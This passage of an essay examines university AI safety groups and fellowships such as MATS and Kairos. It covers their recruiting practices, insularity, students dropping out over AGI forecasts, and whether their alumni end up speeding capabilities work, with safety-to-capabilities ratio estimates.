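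### Whether a club is the right form

In early 2022, a contributor to the EA Forum argued that AI safety was a poor fit for university clubs. The contributor expected fewer than 1% of members to find jobs in the field, citing recent hiring rounds at Anthropic and Redwood Research with about 100 applicants for every place. Clubs would be hard to sustain, the contributor argued, if hardly any members could do the work they were devoted to, and organizers would waste much of their time running them. The contributor wanted organizers to leave their groups and recruit directly for AI safety jobs, using online courses and workshops shared between universities.

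One reply blamed the low acceptance rate on vague job advertisements, which invited almost anyone to apply, and noted that general AI clubs do well even though good AI jobs are also hard to get. A 1% acceptance rate also doesn't mean that only 1% of applicants ever find work, because each person can apply for many jobs. Georgia Tech's 15 or so placements in 2025-26 equal about 10% of the people it accepted into its courses that year. Even if only five of them were lasting jobs, that would be about 3%.

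The worry that jobs would be scarce has held up better. In an early estimate on the EA Forum, Stephen McAleese put the number of AI safety researchers at about 300, growing by 28% a year, which would give 1,500 by 2030. Kairos and Constellation expected research fellowships to train more people than that in 2026 alone. Hiring has probably grown faster than McAleese projected, but there is still no shortage of qualified applicants for research jobs.

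The contributor's case was weakest on organizers' time, because running a club is good practice for the generalist jobs that the field now struggles to fill, though ordinary members benefit less. The field built the shared programs that the contributor wanted, such as SPAR.

### Groups that teach a subject

Kuhan Jeyapragasan had run both AI safety and EA groups when he compared them in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, in June 2023. With similar outreach, MIT's AI safety program received about five times as many applications as its EA program. It also drew around two dozen winners and top performers from international competitions and students with significant research experience, very few of whom took part in EA activities. Graduate students and professors were more interested too. AI safety organizers had to learn the subject, which better prepared them to move from recruiting into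 research or policy work.

This kind of change addresses part of Banerjee's complaint. One commenter summarized Banerjee's main charge as saying that EA groups offer to help students find their own answer, then steer them toward approved ones. A club with AI safety in its name doesn't make that offer, and students know before they join which problem the group thinks they should work on. More of the members can also judge a technical argument for themselves.

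Jeyapragasan admitted, however, that AI safety groups had put less emphasis on truth-seeking, and that emphasizing it felt "slightly unnatural" there. His figures show who applied but don't measure how well those people reasoned afterwards. EA's standard course at least lists other causes to consider. An AI safety course starts with the cause already chosen, though students can still argue about how likely a catastrophe is or whether working at an AI company helps. A commenter on Banerjee's post suggested pairing each reading with one that argues the opposite, which would also suit AI safety courses.

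Several recruiting habits have carried over, including the selection of promising students. Commenting on Yixiong and Parv's 2025 post, a Georgia Tech organizer wanted to reserve research opportunities for "the best people" and find places for "the most value aligned undergrads". A campus organizer familiar with Kairos's programs says it also screens strongly for applicants who care about making AI go well. Because places are scarce, there is a good case for giving them to people who will use the training for safety, but this selection gives students a reason to agree with the group's views, or at least appear to. Banerjee had noticed the same incentive in EA, where people rewarded him for saying he cared about AI safety and expected him to justify himself once he had doubts.

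Recruiting through friends has a similar drawback. The Harvard and MIT organizers asked well-placed students to message their classmates. These students knew who might enjoy the program, but a friend's invitation is harder to turn down than one sent to a mailing list. Adam, the Harvard student who went on to Redwood, made most of his close friends in the group. Anyone in his position who came to doubt the arguments would have had to worry about friendships as well as career plans. Hawking had warned that if people get respect and friends only for saying that AI safety is a big deal, some will say it for that reason.

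One-to-one talks can be better than lectures for independent judgment, since the student can object and get an answer. This depends on whether the organizer can accept a no. James advised organizers that it was not their job to convert anyone, and that people who accept this have better conversations. Yixiong and Parv, by contrast, wrote in a joking tone that one advantage of graduate students is that they "apply to whatever jobs you shove in front of them!" This is close to the attitude that put Hawking off.

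In the groups' defense, students who avoid them will still meet recruiters. Yixiong and Parv observe that it is hard to get students to commit time without promising them something, usually a lot of money after graduation. Banerjee had joined EA partly to get away from what he called Columbia's "sellout culture". An AI safety club may well make a student think harder about their career than a bank's recruiting dinner would.

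The pressure is harder to escape when the same circle of people runs the programs students join next. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field whose researchers often work, live and socialize together, publish on their own forums, and depend on a small set of donors with ties to EA. It warns that groupthink can be mistaken for truth in these conditions. (Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving.) The article is about the whole field, but campus groups are the way in. A student may hear the same view of AI risk from an organizer, a retreat speaker and a fellowship mentor who have all read the same authors and are funded by the same donors. Their agreement should count for much less than agreement among three people who reached their views independently.

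Insularity helps a small field move faster, because people who know each other can skip a lot of vetting. It may be declining on campuses, though. Transformer reports that safety research is gaining ground in ordinary computer science departments. Georgia Tech's group once could not find a professor with an active interest, but by 2025 it was trying out faculty members as research mentors. Professors with their own funding and reputations risk little by telling a student that an argument is bad.

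### Leaving university early

The most drastic career change these groups might encourage is dropping out of university. Kairos reports that more people are doing this to work on AI safety, but gives no number. An organizer at the University of Chicago counted three such dropouts there by 2025, and thought that the students most serious about having an impact before advanced AI arrives tend to drop out. This organizer thought advanced AI was much less likely to arrive soon than most organizers did.

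Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, left and became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she told Forbes, as quoted in Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or surpasses people in all areas. Students can develop such fears, and the idea of quitting, without a campus group. In *How do I plan my life*, a computer science student due to graduate in 2028 considered dropping out partly because AI might ruin the job market.

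Nikola Jurković, the former deputy director of the Harvard group, has argued for leaving college. In a remark quoted in Briefly's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, he said that if AI is going to automate your career by the end of the decade, every year in college is a year taken from an already short career. The argument depends almost entirely on the forecast. Two more years of study would use up 40% of a working life that ends in five years, but only 5% of one that lasts forty. Briefly also cites experts who doubted that AGI was near because progress seemed to be stalling. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so that is no longer much of a reason to stay.

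A better reason not to drop out is that programs such as SPAR and MATS turn away most applicants, so a student could give up a degree and still not get a job in AI safety. That could happen to someone like the student from the class of 2028, who wanted to help but did not expect to become a brilliant researcher. One reply in the 2022 debate over clubs mentioned three leaders in the field who had never started or never finished an undergraduate degree, but people who dropped out and failed are much less likely to come to mind.

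The student also bears nearly all of the risk, while a campus group or its funder can count a quick placement as a success. Organizers are therefore badly placed to give neutral advice about dropping out. They could reasonably suggest taking time off from a degree after getting into a program, as Adam did. A student who does that can start just as soon as one who drops out, and can go back if the work is a bad fit or the forecast turns out to be wrong.

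## Whether campus groups supply people to capabilities work

A student who trains for AI safety and can't find a job in it still has skills that AI companies pay well for. Some critics therefore think campus groups help companies with capabilities work, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. A group could speed up AI development in three ways: its members could take capabilities jobs, they could do safety work that lets a company release products sooner, or the group's outreach could spread excitement about AI. There is little evidence on any of these, and most of it comes from MATS or from the AI safety movement as a whole.

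### Members who take capabilities jobs

Without full lists of former members, nobody knows how many do capabilities work. The comments on Jeyapragasan's 2023 post, *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, include some anecdotes. One commenter knew people who had come through AI safety outreach, though not through the newer campus groups, and went into capabilities because they couldn't or wouldn't find safety jobs. Other comments mentioned recent graduates who applied for both kinds of job, and MATS participants who talked or joked about having to work on capabilities if no safety job came up. These accounts are plausible, given the competition for research jobs.

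MATS has better data, from a 2024 survey of alumni of its first four programs. Of the 72 who answered, 49% worked or interned on alignment or control, 29% did alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) worked on capabilities. MATS had first reported 7% for capabilities, then removed two people who fell outside the period and two who had answered too late. But only 46% of the alumni responded, and those who had left for capabilities work may have been less likely to answer a survey from a safety program.

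A commenter on Bergal's post, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, wrote in 2026 that MATS has eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. The commenter refers to "our alumni" and is apparently Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS. MATS counts 80% of its alumni as working in safety. If the ratio covers the same people, about 10% are in capabilities roles, or some 45 of the 446 people who had gone through the program. Chris Clay estimated that 4.5% of the fellowship alumni he traced worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, which leaves out capabilities work at other companies.

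MATS is an imperfect proxy for campus groups. It accepted 4.3% of first-stage applicants in summer 2025, according to Kidd's comments on his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), while Georgia Tech's group accepted most of its technical applicants the following spring. Three-fifths of the alumni in the 2024 survey had a master's degree or a doctorate, so many had probably chosen a technical career before they applied, which a first-year student may not have done. MATS's figures also leave out everyone it rejected, and those people may be the most likely to settle for a capabilities job. But a six-week reading course teaches too little machine learning to get anyone a job at an AI company, so there is probably no risk of most campus members taking capabilities jobs as a result.

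### The ratio argument

Defenders of field-building generally accept that some recruits will end up in capabilities work, and argue that the safety workers outweigh them. Suppose a group adds S safety workers and C capabilities workers who would not otherwise have done that work. If each safety worker does an amount of good b, and each capabilities worker does an amount of harm h, the group helps overall only if

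S/C > h/b

If one safety worker does ten times as much good as one capabilities worker does harm, the group does net harm only if it adds more than ten capabilities workers for each safety worker.

Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, estimated that one additional typical MATS participant working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. He thought most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety had more easy problems left to solve. Jeyapragasan thought AI was already getting so much attention that a few more capabilities researchers would make little difference. A reply under his post, apparently his own, gave guesses at what campus groups were producing, but added, "I don't really trust my numbers." The 2026 comment from MATS gives a break-even ratio far more favorable to field-building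 than Kidd's, but says 1:10 wouldn't be crazy.

The sources state these ratios in different directions. The last column of the table puts safety first in every case.

| Estimate | As stated | Safety to capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even, Kidd, 2023 | One safety worker is worth 5 to 10 capabilities workers | 1:5 to 1:10 |
| Break-even, Jeyapragasan, 2023 | Capabilities to safety, perhaps above 10:1 | Beyond 1:10 |
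| Break-even, MATS comment, 2026 | Safety to capabilities, about 1:100 | 1:100, possibly 1:10 |
| Campus groups' output, 2023 guess | Capabilities to safety, 1:10 to 1:50, most likely 1:20 | 10:1 to 50:1, most likely 20:1 |
| MATS alumni, 2026 | Safety to capabilities, 8:1 | 8:1 |

On these numbers, field-building does much more good than harm. With eight safety workers for every capabilities worker, MATS would do net harm only if one capabilities worker did more than eight times as much harm as one safety worker did good, and all three break-even estimates put the harm below the good. But these estimates are guesses by people who run or have run such programs, and the one from MATS grew at least tenfold in three years without a published calculation.

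One commenter also doubted the guess about campus groups and would have been surprised by a ratio as good as 10:1. The commenter wanted more data, which is hard to collect because most of the effects come several years after a student joins. MATS's later ratio of 8:1 somewhat supports this doubt, since a program that selects so heavily should do better than a campus group. The comparison is rough, though, because the 2023 guess weighed contributions to research, while MATS counted jobs.

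Another commenter suggested that a group should at least avoid worsening the balance in the whole field, which they put at about 20 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. A comment on Bergal's post illustrates this test with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program adds 500 to each side, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1, but the number of capabilities researchers grows by 5%. That is an improvement if what matters is safety's share of the field, but a loss if the world mainly needs more time, so the test does little to settle the disagreement.

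Kidd also argued that most MATS participants would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway. If so, MATS isn't responsible for all of its alumni in capabilities jobs, or for the safety careers of those who had already decided on one. The best outcome for a group is persuading a student to work on safety instead of capabilities, since this adds a person to safety work and removes one from capabilities work. Undergraduates are easier to redirect than doctoral students, but a group is also more likely to be their reason for going into AI at all.

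### Safety work that helps companies move faster

The ratio argument depends on the assumption that safety work does good. When Kairos announced its $50 million in September 2026, a commenter asked how it would keep the people it trained from helping AI companies move faster. The commenter thought extra safety research could make matters worse if the real shortage was in political work.

A campus organizer replied that safety is so much more neglected than capabilities that training one researcher for each side would probably still be worthwhile, and that Kairos's ratio is much better than one to one. The objector was unconvinced and proposed an example in which AI progress requires nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, plenty of people want the capabilities jobs because they pay well, and a program trains equal numbers of both.

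The answer depends on whether safety staff are in short supply. In an example with invented numbers, a company has 100 safety researchers, so it can use 900 capabilities researchers. A program trains ten of each, and the company hires them all. With 110 safety researchers, the company can use 990 capabilities researchers, so it hires another 80 from its existing applicants, and its work goes 10% faster.

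Now suppose that the company already has 150 safety researchers, more than it needs, and that a lack of computing power keeps it at 900 capabilities researchers. Ten more safety researchers don't change its pace, and the ten new capabilities researchers only take jobs that others would have filled. The program has no effect on speed. (If capabilities researchers were the ones in short supply, ten more would speed things up by about 1%.)

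When safety staff are scarce, they account for the whole speed-up, so a program that trained only safety researchers would cause just as much of it, and MATS's 8:1 ratio is no defense. But safety researchers also do some good. In the objector's example, each one makes room for nine capabilities researchers, so each must do more good than those nine do harm. Kidd's 2023 break-even estimate suggests that one safety researcher offsets the harm of five to ten capabilities researchers, which would make the good and harm about equal. The 2026 estimate is a hundred, which would mean that safety researchers do far more good than harm even in this example.

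It also seems unlikely that companies are short of safety staff in this way. Kidd wrote in 2025 that the number of people working in safety research was growing by about 25% a year, while the leading AI companies were growing two- to threefold. If the companies needed a fixed proportion of safety staff, they could have kept up that pace for long only by hiring an ever larger share of the field. Safety researchers could still be scarce for particular tasks, such as making a model reliable enough to sell.

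A commenter on Bergal's post worried about that kind of work. Some methods may make today's systems dependable but fail on systems much smarter than people. Companies could then sell more and build faster without being any closer to controlling those smarter systems. Whether current methods will work on them is one of the main disputes in alignment research, and counting jobs can't resolve it.

A few people from AI safety have sold services that speed up AI development. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in an exchange with Kidd that young people who are encouraged to found safety organizations will by default build "vaguely safety-adjacent" training environments (simulated tasks for training AI models) and sell them to the big labs. Kidd knew of only two such startups that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety.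 Habryka answered that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that there would be many more within a year or two. The number of startups is also a poor measure of their effect, since one successful supplier could affect AI development more than dozens of small nonprofits.

### Excitement about AI

Jeyapragasan acknowledged that past writing and outreach about alignment seemed to have sped up AI significantly, perhaps more than they had helped with safety. A commenter on Bergal's post argued that if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as a result of this outreach, it has probably done more harm than good so far.

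Habryka found that conclusion plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who counts the harms so broadly must count the benefits the same way, including a community with a long public record of taking the risks seriously. Bergal agreed with his reasoning and thought that without the movement, AI might have arrived somewhat later, but the world would have been less prepared for it. She also expected any future speed-up from the movement to be much smaller, because so much money and attention now go into AI for other reasons.

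This history doesn't tell us much about campus groups, since all three companies existed before most of the groups did. The 2023 reply under Jeyapragasan's post argued that the groups seldom create an interest in AI that students didn't already have. That seems even more likely now that students use AI every day. But it also weakens the case for the groups, because students who hear about AI's dangers in the news have less need to learn about them from a club.

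### Safeguards

In 2022, one of the Harvard and MIT organizers advised the new Southern California group that an educational program about AI attracts many people who are excited about the technology and don't care much about safety. Many students in the Harvard and MIT research program seemed to fit this description. The organizer saw a chance to persuade people who would otherwise go into capabilities work, but thought a group should avoid using its resources to teach machine learning to people who would do that work anyway. The organizer suggested starting with several weeks on safety, so that people who weren't interested would leave before the technical material.

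This conflicts with the view of the Harvard and MIT organizers, who regretted leaving interpretability until late in the course. A course that begins with the technical work instead of the risks keeps more technical students who might come to care about the risks, but it also trains some who never will. The choice matters more for an engineering curriculum such as ARENA than for an intro fellowship, whose technical content the organizer did not expect to advance capabilities. Nearly everyone in Georgia Tech's ARENA cohorts stopped working with the group, so the group had little influence over how they used what they learned.

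Programs also try to select people for their motives. MATS advertised mainly through AI safety channels, required applicants to know the material of an intro fellowship, and asked them difficult questions about safety. It also paid much less than an industry internship. Kidd later wrote on LessWrong that accepting a lower salary is a good signal of someone's values. MATS cut its stipend from $50 an hour to $30 in two steps, though he said the first cut was meant to support more people. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without pay.

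Campus groups can't select this way, because they don't pay ordinary members. But they do serve as a filter for later programs. In his notes to the 2023 post, Kidd said MATS was directing more of its advertising at AI safety student groups. The campus organizer in the Kairos thread thought Kairos did a good job of screening for motive, but conceded that nobody can do it perfectly and that programs probably vary in how hard they try.

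Habryka doubts the screening works. He told Kidd that by the end of a recent MATS program, half of the participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd said this was wrong in his experience, but he agreed that more of the mentors now care mainly about whether someone can do research, which he considered a good thing. He also said MATS's workshops and reading groups on AI safety strategy had generally drawn little interest. AI companies want the same research skills for capabilities work, so participants' motives matter more when they are chosen for skill.

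Another safeguard is to train people for policy work, since that training teaches little that would help a company build a stronger model. The campus organizer pointed to such programs in reply to the Kairos objection, and the objector agreed that they seemed more straightforwardly good. At Georgia Tech, about a quarter of the places on the 2025-26 courses were for policy.

The organizer also said Kairos helps people think through whether to work on safety at an AI company. The objector wanted a stronger program, one that encourages people to leave their jobs if they come to think they are making things worse, and wasn't sure the field had a good record of this. A campus group could discuss the question with members before they apply, but people have usually graduated by the time they have such a job.

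### Whether a safety job at an AI company is a success

People who fund and run these programs generally count safety jobs at AI companies as safety work. Bergal's examples of high-impact careers include Wu at OpenAI and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. In the MATS survey, alumni on the companies' safety teams generally put themselves under alignment and control, though some also ticked capabilities. How these jobs are classified can greatly change the ratio of safety to capabilities work. If, for illustration, two of every eight MATS alumni in safety roles worked for companies building the most advanced AI, counting those two jobs as helping capabilities would change the ratio from 8:1 to 6:3, or 2:1.

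Habryka would count many of them that way. He thinks the field's growth is "just shoveling" talent into the leading companies, where researchers are pressured to play down the danger. He argued that all this applied work had made little difference, because Kimi K2, a Chinese model, was about as likely to be safe at superhuman levels as anything Anthropic was building. Kidd replied that Anthropic's safety work was worth more than nothing, and that he wanted more people working on safety at both companies. He thought it was bad for the world when AI companies grew faster than the supply of safety researchers.

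A commenter on *Talent needs in technical AI safety* argued that the fewer safety-minded people want to work at OpenAI, the stronger the case for any one of them to go. On the EA Forum, defenders of such jobs say that safety staff can influence the colleagues they eat lunch with, keep track of what a company is doing, and blow the whistle if it behaves recklessly. A critic there asked when they would do so, if not now. These arguments work only if the employee is willing to object and the company has some reason to listen. A safety researcher who can delay a release and one whose work mostly reassures customers would each count as one placement in a group's figures, even though their positions are very different.

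Programs could at least report these jobs separately, so readers could decide how to count them. A reader asked MATS for this breakdown in 2024, and MATS replied that it was researching where each alum worked and would publish the results.
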